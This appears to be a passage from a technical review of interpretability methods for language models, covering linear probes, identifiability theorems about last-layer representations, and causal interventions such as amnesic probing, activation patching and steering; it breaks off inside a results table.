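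A linear probe may succeed even where no later component computes anything like its weighted sum, so its success does not show that the network uses the information. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, one brain region represents whether an apple is ripe, and its activity spills over into a neighbouring region that plays no part in deciding whether to eat the apple. A decoder would succeed on both regions. Barez and colleagues mention that a network's activations can similarly keep "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step accesses. The residual stream makes this likely, because it keeps the output of earlier layers by default.

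Nor does a high score measure how prominent a property is in the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that it tells a researcher only that the information is available, and not how much it shapes the representation. Pohl and colleagues express the difference with two ratios:

sensitivity = I(Y; h) / H(Y)  and  specificity = I(Y; h) / H(h)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a quantity. Knowing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B removes nearly all uncertainty about whether a text is French, so the activations are highly sensitive to that property. They are not at all specific to it, because they also vary with the topic, the grammar and everything else in the text.

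### Features that are not single directions

Pohl and colleagues point out that a decoder's score gives only a lower limit on sensitivity, because a decoder of the wrong form misses information that is present. How often linear probes miss information this way depends on how many features the network represents linearly. Lee and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. Ample evidence supports the weak form, but the strong form has clear counterexamples.

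Among the counterexamples are the days of the week, which GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. Number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Arranging the days in a circle puts Sunday next to Monday and turns "two days later" into a rotation. A linear probe can pick out any one day, because a straight line can separate one corner of a seven-sided figure from the rest. But if the probe has to predict the day's number, the best linear fit explains only 66% of the variation, even though the position on the circle determines the day exactly. Whether the probe succeeds therefore depends on how the researcher codes the property. The network does use the circle, since moving the activations around it changed answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, as researchers had predicted.

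Other shapes are even harder for a linear probe. Lee and colleagues list spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and concentric rings for a token's position in some recurrent networks. No straight line can separate an inner ring from an outer one, so a linear probe could fail completely while a component that measures distance from the centre reads the position easily.

The strong form also assumes that there is a definite set of features to find. It is unclear whether "dog" should count as one feature or as a combination of features for different breeds, and some internal variables, like the counter in a program's loop, may not correspond to anything in the text. A network may also act on a distinction without having a single state for it. A chess program can choose one move over another because a search through thousands of positions favoured it, without storing the reason anywhere. Dennett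 calls this kind of knowledge tacit. A language model could likewise continue French text in French because many separate word associations each favour French words, in which case it would not need a feature for French.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that a probe's failure is poor evidence that information is absent, and recommends trying many different probes. After a linear probe fails, a researcher can look for a circle or another simple shape, redefine the property, or train a small non-linear probe.

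## What the identifiability theorems prove

Linear interfaces favor storing information in linear form, but they do not determine which information a network stores. Some theorists try to derive that from the training objective. If concepts such as "French" help to generate human text, a network that predicts the text well enough should have to represent them, and its last layer should represent them linearly. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) state this argument as an identifiability theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. A hidden quantity is identifiable if the observed data determine it, at least up to a stated class of transformations such as linear maps.

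### A model in which concepts generate text

Liu and colleagues divide a text into a context x and the next token y. They suppose that a list c of latent concepts, hidden variables with a finite number of values each, generated both. For a particular sentence, c might be (French, informal, about cats). The probability of a context together with a next token is then

p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c), where the sum runs over all combinations c

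The term p(y|c) does not contain x, so once the concepts c are known, the context x doesn't help predict the next token y. This is a strong assumption, because it requires c to include every feature of the context that affects the next token. For example, a story that has mentioned someone called Oksana is likely to mention the name again, so c has to include the name. Few people would call all of these features concepts. Liu and colleagues describe the variables as "human-interpretable", but their proof doesn't depend on this.

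In other respects the model is permissive. The concepts can depend on each other in any way, and different combinations can produce the same sentence, which many earlier theorems of this kind ruled out. It follows from the model that

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x)

where p(c|x), the posterior, is the probability of a combination of concepts given the context. The network computes its own p(y|x) with the softmax formula, exp(f(x)·u(y)) / Z(x). Here f(x) stands for the last-layer activations and Z(x) for the sum over the vocabulary. The theorem assumes that training has succeeded completely, so that the two expressions for p(y|x) are equal.

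### Deriving the linear formula

For any combination c that is possible in the context, the rules of probability give

log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y)

The left-hand side does not contain c, so it stays the same if we average the right-hand side over all combinations, with any weights we like. Liu and colleagues use the weights p(c|y). The middle term then becomes a number that depends only on the token. Call the average of the last term R(x, y). Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ removes Z(x) and leaves

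(u(y) − u(y₀))·f(x) = Σ [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + constant − [R(x, y) − R(x, y₀)]

If y is "canapé" and y₀ is "couch", the left-hand side is the log odds of "canapé" against "couch". On the right, the log posterior of each combination is weighted by how well the combination distinguishes the two words. Combinations that include "French" get positive weights because "canapé" is better evidence of French than "couch" is.

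This is one equation, and f(x) has d entries, so solving for it takes d of them. The diversity condition guarantees that enough are available. It requires d + 1 tokens for which the differences u(y₁) − u(y₀), …, u(y_d) − u(y₀) are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The solution is

f(x) = A[log p(c|x)] + b − remainder

where [log p(c|x)] is a list with one entry for every combination of concepts, and A and b are the same for all contexts. If the remainder is negligible, the activations are a linear function of the log posteriors. The diversity condition itself is easy to meet. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, many more than it has activations in a layer.

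The formula gives activations from posteriors, but it usually cannot be used to recover posteriors from activations. Twelve concepts with two values each have 4,096 combinations, and 27 have about 134 million. A layer of 4,096 activations cannot preserve 134 million independent numbers, so A generally has no inverse.

### When the remainder is small

Three further conditions are meant to make the remainder negligible. Let ε be the probability that the most likely combination, given both the context and the next token, is wrong. Liu and colleagues require ε to be close to zero. They also require the total variation distance between what two reference tokens indicate,

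TV = ½ Σ |p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)|

to shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. Their reason for expecting this is that each concept can give rise to many different tokens, so that changing the token should not change the posterior much. Finally, the coverage condition requires log p(c|x, y) and log p(c|x, y₀) to differ by no more than a small number δ for any c. Each pair of reference tokens then contributes an error of at most about 2 × TV × |log ε| + δ.

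The coverage condition is more restrictive than it looks. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c|x, y) − log p(c|x, y₀) = log [p(y|c) / p(y₀|c)] − log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)]

If this is close to zero for every c, then every combination of concepts gives y nearly the same odds against y₀. But French changes the odds of "canapé" against "couch". Choosing reference tokens whose odds don't depend on language does not help, because those odds determine the whole of f(x), so language would then make no difference to the activations either. Under the condition, the log odds can vary between contexts by at most 2δ, where δ is the error the theorem allows. The theorem therefore guarantees the approximation only where the log odds hardly vary. Liu and colleagues intend the condition only for combinations relevant to the text, but their bound sums over every combination.

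This problem does not affect the exact equation, which includes the remainder, and the underlying idea works in a simpler case. Suppose that the context always settles the concepts and that, for any two tokens, each concept adds a fixed amount to their log odds. French might add 6 to the log odds of "canapé" against "couch" in both formal and informal texts. Since the log odds of the reference tokens determine f(x) linearly, changing a text from English to French would always shift f(x) by the same vector, which would be a direction for French. If French added 6 in formal texts and 9 in informal ones, the shift could depend on the tone. Whether a concept has a single direction in the last layer therefore depends partly on the language itself, specifically on how concepts combine to affect word choice.

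### What the experiments test

From their theorem, Liu and colleagues derive a corollary about linear probes. If two contexts differ only in one concept, their activations should be linearly separable, and the weights W of a successful probe should satisfy

W × Ã ≈ I

where à describes how the concept shifts the activations and I is the identity matrix. In other words, a probe for a concept should respond to the shift that this concept produces.

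Nobody knows the true latent concepts behind real text, so Liu and colleagues tested the corollary instead of the theorem. They took 27 sets of word pairs from an earlier study, each with between 4 and 228 pairs, such as "accept" and "accepts", "actor" and "actress", or "April" and "avril". For each set, they computed the average difference between the activations of the paired words and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of word apart. They then scaled all the vectors to unit length and took the dot product of each probe's weights with each average difference. The corollary predicts a value close to 1 when both come from the same set, and a lower value otherwise. In models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, the table of products resembled an identity matrix, as predicted. The pattern also appeared when they computed the differences from one half of the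 pairs and trained the probes on the other half. A baseline with shuffled labels showed how much agreement to expect by chance. Eight new contrasts, including "authentic" against "fake", gave similar results.

These experiments are good evidence that the last layer has linear structure, but they only weakly support the theorem's explanation of it. A linear probe trained to separate two groups will usually point roughly from the average of one to the average of the other. Probes for different concepts will usually point in unrelated directions, which are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that this happens even with random concepts. The table would look much the same if the activations differed consistently between the two kinds of word, even if they had nothing to do with posteriors.

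Simulated data allow a more direct test, because the experimenter chooses the concepts. Liu and colleagues generated data from three binary concepts and trained a network to predict a hidden part of each observation from the rest. A linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately when the network had more observed variables, which gave it more evidence about the concepts. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the observations to nearly determine the concepts, though the network was a small three-layer MLP and the data did not resemble language.

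Liu and colleagues also tried to check whether the conditions hold in real models. They combined the outputs of the 27 probes into a single distribution and used the share of probability outside its largest entry as a stand-in for ε. This was at least 0.7473 for about 95% of the examples. They argue that the error is still small, because TV × |log ε| was below 0.09 for every concept. But |log ε| is small only because ε is large. With the same TV values and an ε of 0.01, the product would reach 1.35 for one concept. The derivation of the bound also treats the most likely combination as almost certain, but at an ε of 0.75 its probability is only 0.25. Liu and colleagues do not regard the stand-in as an estimate of the true ε, and it is probably best to treat the conditions as untested.

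Some members of the same team later tried to recover concepts from activations without labels. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from a version of the formula that lists each concept's log posterior separately, and look for a way to undo the mixing. They call this problem "inherently ill-posed" because many sets of concepts would produce the same activations. To choose among them, they assume that only a few concepts are active in any one text. In the smallest Pythia model, the components they found correlated at about 0.73 with the outputs of supervised probes for the 27 concepts. That is a fairly good match, but the researchers supplied the assumption about active concepts themselves, and they needed the labelled word pairs to tell which component went with which concept. *Concept Component Analysis* acknowledges that even under this assumption, several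 solutions may fit equally well and some may capture noise.

### Two concepts that predict the same tokens

A toy case shows why data alone may not determine the concept. It is an illustration and not an instance of the theorem. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, a French word (token 1) and an English word (token 0). French-speaking writers produce token 1 with probability 0.9, and other writers with probability 0.1. If π is the posterior probability that the writer speaks French, then

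p(token 1|x) = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

Now consider a rival concept, whether the text comes from a French website. Suppose that 90% of writers on French websites speak French, compared with 10% elsewhere. The probability of token 1 is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on French websites and 0.18 on others. Let ρ be the posterior probability that the website is French. If the context contains no evidence about the writer except through the website, then π = 0.1 + 0.8ρ, so ρ = 1.25π − 0.125. Substituting this into the website concept's prediction gives

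0.18 + 0.64ρ = 0.18 + 0.8π − 0.08 = 0.1 + 0.8π

The two concepts predict exactly the same tokens for every π between 0.1 and 0.9, the range in which ρ is a genuine probability.

| Writer speaks French (π) | Website is French (ρ) | Probability of token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 |

No amount of text would be evidence for one concept over the other, and training a network to predict the tokens does not favour tracking either one. The two are closely related, since ρ rises whenever π does, and a probe that detects when one is above a half also detects when the other is. But they are about different things, and a Polish speaker posting on a French website is a counterexample to only one of them.

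Liu and colleagues could reply that their theorem requires the text to determine the concepts almost completely. If every context revealed the website, this requirement would favour the website concept, because the writer's language would still be uncertain. But the requirement is a stipulation about latent concepts, and in this example the writer's language explains the choice of word.

Other rival concepts satisfy the requirement as well as the originals do. Suppose the original concepts are language (French or English) and tone (formal or informal). A rival pair keeps language but replaces tone with a contrived concept, "match", which is true of formal French and informal English and false of the rest. Both pairs distinguish the same four kinds of text. The theorem's conditions refer only to these four kinds, so they hold for one pair exactly when they hold for the other. The theorem therefore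 does not favor tone over match, although people find tone natural and match bizarre.

The toy case also helps explain the conditions on the remainder. Suppose that half of all writers speak French, that some contexts make clear whether the writer does, and that the network has a single activation f, equal to the log odds of token 1. Without its remainder, the linear formula would give f = 0.8 × log [π / (1 − π)], which is 3.68 when π is 0.99 and 5.53 when π is 0.999. The true values are 2.11 and 2.19, and f can never exceed log 9, or about 2.20, because the probability of token 1 never exceeds 0.9. The formula gets worse as the concept becomes more certain because TV is 0.8 here, which is far from small. A linear probe would still classify every context correctly, since f is positive exactly when π is above a half. High probe accuracy is therefore compatible with a large remainder. Liu and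 colleagues treat their probes' accuracy on unseen word pairs as a sign that the remainder is small, but it does not establish that.

### What the outputs determine without latent concepts

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) avoid these problems by not assuming latent concepts. They ask which linear properties two networks must share if their next-token probabilities match for every text.

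Suppose that both networks have d activations in the last layer, and that the first satisfies the diversity condition. Equal probabilities mean equal log odds, so

(u(y) − u(y₀))·f(x) = (ũ(y) − ũ(y₀))·f̃(x)

for every token y, where the tilde marks the second network. The d equations for the reference tokens determine f(x), and the result is f(x) = M f̃(x) for some fixed invertible matrix M. A probe with weights w on the first network therefore gives the same scores as a probe with weights Mᵀw on the second, since w·M f̃(x) = (Mᵀw)·f̃(x). If French is linearly decodable from the last layer of one network, it is linearly decodable from the last layer of every such network with the same outputs.

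Marconato and colleagues extend this known result to networks of different widths and to networks that do not satisfy the diversity condition. In those cases, a linear map relates only the parts of the activations that affect the output probabilities. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including non-linearly, so a property that depends on them may hold in one network and fail in another.

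Marconato and colleagues also define linear probing differently from most researchers. Take a text s and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". A network can be linearly probed for q if a linear function of the activations for s alone predicts how likely the network is to answer "yes" or "no" to s followed by q. The probe has to match the network's own answers instead of a researcher's labels, which ties it more closely to what the network does. The definition is very demanding because the prediction has to be exact for every possible text, including gibberish. The theorem proves only that equivalent networks either all have this property or all lack it. Marconato and colleagues leave the question of why any network should have it to future work.

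The theorem doesn't depend on meaning either. The difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" tends to be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues point out that the same could be true of two pairs of random strings, and their results would still apply. This parallelism amounts to a regularity in the output probabilities, in which the log odds within one pair are the same multiple of the log odds within the other in every context.

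The theory places no restriction on how a network computes f(x), so it also covers a lookup table that stores a list of activations for every text. If such a table had the same outputs as Llama-3.1-8B and the same number of last-layer activations, the same properties would be linearly decodable from its last layer. A successful last-layer probe therefore gives no evidence about how the network processes text beyond what its outputs already give.

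Two real networks never have exactly the same outputs, and small differences can matter. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, even when no linear map approximately relates their activations. In their construction, both models place each input close to the unembedding of its correct label, but they arrange the labels differently, so that a label's neighbours in one model are far from it in the other. As the unembeddings grow longer, both models give almost all the probability to the same label for each input. They differ only in which of the remaining labels is most likely. KL divergence gives these labels almost no weight, but the linear map depends on the odds of all the labels. Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers that performed about equally well but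 had dissimilar representations. They define a stricter distance, based on how log odds vary, and prove that models close by this measure have similar representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure, so large language models may come closer to the ideal case than small classifiers do.

Real networks may also be more alike than the theorem requires. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers often find parallel differences in the full activation space, although the theorem guarantees them only in the part that affects the outputs. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that the training algorithm or the architecture makes certain kinds of network more likely.

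### Use at the last layer

The diversity condition has a consequence for the claim that a network uses the information a probe recovers. Suppose we move the last-layer activations from f to f + tv, where v is any direction and t is the distance. The log odds of token y against y₀ then change by

t × v·(u(y) − u(y₀))

This is zero for all the reference tokens only if v is perpendicular to every difference u(y) − u(y₀). These differences span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Moving along any direction in the last layer therefore changes the odds of at least one token. If a probe for French finds the direction w there, the network's output depends on where the activations lie along w.

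This is use only in a thin sense. It holds for every direction in the last layer, including one that a researcher fitted to the results of coin tosses. The effect can also be tiny. In a layer with two activations and three tokens whose unembeddings are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), the diversity condition holds, but increasing the second activation by 1 raises the odds of the third token by only 0.1%. The affected token may also have nothing to do with French. Lee and colleagues propose a stricter definition, on which a network uses a representation of a feature only if changing the representation produces the corresponding change in the output. For French, the change should make the output more or less French. Intervention experiments can test whether it does.

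If the diversity condition fails, successful decoding does not show that the network has a concept even in the thin sense. The activations can then move in some directions without changing any token's probability, and a probe might succeed along one of them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that the activations of a model that predicts tokens perfectly can still vary freely in such directions. The paper is concerned with models that feed their activations back into themselves instead of producing a token at each step. In these models, variation that doesn't affect the next token might still affect later ones, so good next-token predictions do not guarantee that the process will stay accurate over later steps.

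The argument does not extend to earlier layers, because only the last layer feeds directly into the unembedding. A direction in layer 1 may affect layer 2 in a way that a later layer cancels, and no theorem about the final linear map can rule this out. Neither theorem therefore covers Kim and Lee's result for French after the first layer. Liu and colleagues list this restriction to the last layer as a limitation, and add that some linear structure found in middle layers fades or changes before the output.

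Even at the last layer, the linear formula allows representations that look non-linear. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have found non-linear representations most often in the last layer, including spirals for numbers. These spirals are consistent with the formula, because a concept with a hundred values has a hundred log posteriors, and a linear map can arrange them along a spiral. At most, then, the formula guarantees a single direction for concepts with two values.

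### Learning the concept or letting a theorist extract it

Liu and colleagues take their theorem as evidence that language models capture the factors that generate text. They say that human text encodes the simplified model of the world that people think with, and that language models learn to imitate this model rather than the world itself. There is a good argument for their view. To predict the probability of "canapé" correctly in every context, a network must respond to whatever in the context indicates French. If the linear formula holds, the activations also follow the probability of French as evidence for it accumulates. This looks more like a judgement that the text is French than a by-product of counting words. The argument applies to any sufficiently good predictor, so the state would not be peculiar to one training run.

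The opposing view is that the theorem proves only that a theorist who already has the concept could extract it. The concept enters the proof as part of the theorist's description of the text. Calculating the matrix A requires p(c|y), the probability that a text is French given that the next token is "canapé", and this requires texts that someone has sorted by language. Like the probe's weights, A is not part of the network. A meteorologist with good records can similarly convert the height of the mercury in a barometer into the probability of rain. The conversion may be simple and reliable, but it relies on a concept of rain that the meteorologist has and the barometer lacks. The rival concepts strengthen this view, because a theorist who started with one of them (whether the website is French, tone, or match) could extract it from the same activations.

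There are two replies to this. The first is that a theorist always needs a concept to look for it. A psychologist who tests whether a child understands "more" starts from an adult's concept of more, and the child's answers will also fit contrived alternatives that no one has thought to exclude. If this showed that the concept exists only in the psychologist's description, no child would have any concepts. The second reply is that the network's last layer determines which words the network produces, whereas the barometer's mercury doesn't control anything.

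The replies refute the inference from the extraction argument to the conclusion that networks lack concepts, but they don't make the theorem evidence that networks have them. The psychologist can vary the task, see whether the child corrects mistakes, and find out what else the child can do with the idea. The theorem has no counterpart to these tests, because its only premise about the network is that its outputs match the true probabilities. The lookup table also satisfies that premise, and its stored activations also determine which words it outputs.

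This limits what the theorems can contribute to the debate about possession. Someone who thinks that producing the right outputs is enough for having a concept doesn't need the theorems, because the outputs already settle the matter. Anyone who also cares how a system produces its outputs will want evidence that distinguishes a language model from a lookup table, such as the effects of altering its activations or the function a state serves in the rest of the network. The theorems are more useful for the narrower purpose of explaining why we should expect a probe on the last layer of a good predictor to work for many properties that affect word choice. The better they explain this, the less a successful last-layer probe adds to what the model's predictions already showed.

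## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

Researchers test whether a network uses what a probe recovers by changing the activations while the network runs and observing the effect on its output. These interventions include removing the direction that the probe found, adding a direction, replacing activations with those from another input, and blocking an attention link between two positions.

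### Removing a decoded direction

To remove a direction w, a researcher subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The earlier probe has w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1, and the French text has activations h = (1.5, 0.5, 4). Here w·h = 2.5 and w·w = 5, so subtracting (2.5/5)w from h gives h′ = (0.5, 1, 4). After this removal, w·h′ is 0 for every text, so the probe scores every text −1. The network's remaining layers then run on h′. If they depend on where the activations lie along w, the output should change.

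In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made this into a general test. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe often succeeds using another. They therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this procedure to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed.

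Removing hundreds of directions does damage regardless of what they carry, so as a control they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. As a second control, they gave the network the true label back and retrained its output step to check whether they had removed more than the intended property.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
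|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

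The clearest evidence that BERT uses what the probe finds is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing the directions that encode them lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, and restoring the labels brought it back to 97.3%. In a version of the test with hidden words, accuracy also fell most where one would expect, from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, and BERT began to predict words like "rotate" in place of "and". The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. The test removed 738 of 768 directions, which leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%.

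Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, yet removing them did no harm. This result applies to only one place in the network and one task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the same removal lowered its score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six is a small number for such a test. The layer where a probe is most accurate is also a poor guide to where the network uses the information. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), in every pretrained model tested, the probe was most accurate at a different layer from the one where removing its direction did the most harm.

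### Missed use and apparent use

A network can use information and still perform equally well when one copy of it is removed. Suppose two activations x₁ and x₂ are both 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). The neuron outputs 0 on French text and 1 on other text. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero doesn't change its output, so a researcher who tests them separately would conclude that the neuron uses neither. Setting both to zero makes the neuron output 1 on French text too. For this reason, Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not establish that a network ignores the information.

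Later layers can also rebuild what a researcher has removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists such "self-repair" among the known complications of intervention methods.

One easy safeguard is to train a new probe after removing a direction. *Refit the Probe* found that removing a single probe direction left the property readable, so the change in output could not show whether the network needed the property. Erasing all the directions that linear probes could find showed that the networks did depend on them. Another safeguard is to remove the direction at every layer, so that later layers cannot restore it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this in an 80-layer model to find out why some of its answers "derailed".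 Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the derailing intact.

The opposite error occurs when a removal does damage unrelated to the property. Suppose w·h is 10.5 for French texts and 9.5 for the rest, with an average of 10. Removal sets it to 0, a value that never occurred in training. The output of later layers may deteriorate even if they don't use the difference between 9.5 and 10.5. Removing a random direction for comparison would not reveal the problem, because the activations along most random directions are small and removing them changes little. Setting w·h to its average is safer, because this erases only the difference between the languages.

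*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, where they can trigger computations that ordinary inputs do not. One remedy is to change the activations less, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two ways to do this in place of repeated removal. Mean projection removes only the direction between the averages of two classes. LEACE uses a formula to remove everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible.

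Removing a direction can have a real effect that contradicts the hypothesis being tested. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small model at a stage of training when it chose the right name in a sentence less often than chance. The activations at a name's second mention linearly encoded that the name had occurred before, and the direction encoding this was a plausible cause of the errors. Removing it should then have improved the predictions, but removing more of it made them steadily worse, while control directions had no comparable effect. The model's output evidently depended on the direction, but the hypothesis was wrong about what the direction did.

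### Patching, steering and blocking attention

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies activations from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves. To test a probe, the researcher copies only the component along its direction. If h₁ comes from a French text and h₂ from an English one, the patched activations are

h₂′ = h₂ + [(w·h₁ − w·h₂) / w·w] w

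The patched value along w is one the network produced for a real text, although its combination with the rest of h₂ may still be unnatural. If patching switches the output to French, the component was sufficient to switch it in that context. Removing the component from a French text tests whether it was necessary there, which it was if the output becomes less French.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations:

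h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and v can be either a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations of two kinds of text. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering from Chinese towards English cut the share of Chinese characters in the output to 0.1%. A random direction of equal length left it at 86.6%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, not just its size.

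*Steering the Language Axis* also removed the language direction from one layer at a time in Qwen 3.5-2B. Removing it from an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters in the output close to its normal 89%, but removing it from the final layer cut the share to 17.6%. The paper interprets this drop as a fallback to English, not as proof that this one direction is strictly necessary. If Qwen has an early language signal like the one Kim and Lee found in Llama-3.1-8B, its output may not depend on that signal. Later layers might not use it, or might recompute the language from the tokens.

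Researchers can block attention to a position to test whether the network needs information from it, without knowing which direction in the activations encodes that information. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting one position's score to minus infinity gives it a weight of zero, and the head spreads its attention over the other positions.

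### A task with known structure

Nobody knows in advance which properties a language model needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Brackets must close in the reverse of the order they opened. To choose the right closing bracket, a network needs information about the stack top, which is the most recently opened bracket that hasn't been closed. After ([{ the stack top is {, so the only closing bracket allowed is }.

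The same structure has two other properties, depth and distance. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which is three in this example. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. All three properties can be calculated exactly for any sequence.

The networks had two layers, one attention head per layer, and at most 64 activations per position. The basic task had 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and four harder versions had up to 40 types or a depth of 18. The main measure was long-distance accuracy, which covers only brackets that close at least 10 positions after they open. On the basic task, the networks scored between 98.2% and 100%.

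A linear probe identified the stack top with 100% accuracy, but probes did much worse on depth and distance. For depth, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 in the basic network with 64 activations. For distance, it was only 0.35, and the predictions had more error overall than if the probe had always guessed the average, so distance was hardly decodable. The attention pattern also indicated the stack top. When the networks had to choose a closing bracket, the head in the second layer placed at least 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket, compared with about 1.3% if it had spread its attention evenly.

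Intervening on these properties had very different effects on accuracy. Removing the depth direction from the harder networks did not reduce long-distance accuracy. Removing the eight directions most closely aligned with the distance probe reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, whereas removing eight random directions reduced it by 48.5. Blocking attention to the true stack top reduced accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a randomly chosen link. The random link is a weak comparison, because when a head places 98% of its attention in one place, blocking a link to any other place removes very little of it.

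Patching supports the same conclusion without relying on that comparison. Sharma and colleagues replaced an opening bracket with one of the wrong type, which made the network predict the wrong closing bracket. They then copied in activations from the original run at the position of the prediction. This recovered none of the correct predictions when the activations came from before the second layer's attention step, and all of them when they came from after it. Sharma and colleagues point out that the complete recovery is automatic, because no later step uses information from other positions. The evidence therefore comes from the failure before that step, which shows that the position did not yet hold the information needed to predict the correct bracket.

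The evidence that the network doesn't use depth and distance is less secure. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe-aligned directions from the head's queries and keys, the two lists of numbers it compares to determine where to attend. Attention to the stack top fell by 0.78 with 8 directions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that the decoded geometry helps compute where the head attends. Removing probe-aligned directions from the residual stream may have had so little effect because the probes read activations after the last layer, where removal would come too late to change attention. However, the test on queries and keys had no control that removed random directions, and removing random directions from the residual stream was very damaging, so some of the fall in attention may be unrelated to depth or distance.

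Removing the stack-top probe's direction from the residual stream also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the residual stream is the unembedding's only input, so the bracket's type must pass through it for the network to predict the right closing bracket. The removal probably left enough of that information behind, and removing the depth probe's direction may have done the same for depth.

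Long-distance accuracy also measures only whether a network chooses the right type of closing bracket. In the training data, a sequence could end only at depth 0, and at the maximum depth the next bracket had to be a closing one. A network might use depth to make these predictions without any effect on its long-distance accuracy. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the networks use one attention link to match brackets, but weaker evidence that they do not use depth at all.

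Sharma and colleagues found a similar mechanism in networks of the same size trained on simple sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Blocking the link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth used links in both of its layers, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both. Large models have many more routes, so this redundancy is likely to be a bigger problem in them. Both tasks also depend on retrieving a single item, which suits a single attention link. A task that combines several properties might show a smaller gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses.

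### Steering between concepts in larger models

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They used a linear map to approximate how the activations for a "child" such as Tokyo determine later activations for its "parent", Japan. They then inverted this map to get a direction for "part of Japan" in the space of the children's activations.

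They scored these directions in two ways. Accuracy is the share of children for which the true parent's direction gives the largest weighted sum. Causality is the share of successful steering attempts. Given "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany at every layer:

h ← h + β|h|(v_Germany − v_France)

Here |h| is the length of h, and β sets the strength. An attempt succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The children in the test came from branches of the hierarchy that were not used to fit the maps, and the models could answer multiple-choice questions about them correctly. Each cell below gives accuracy, then causality.

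| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.14 | 0.92, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.65 |
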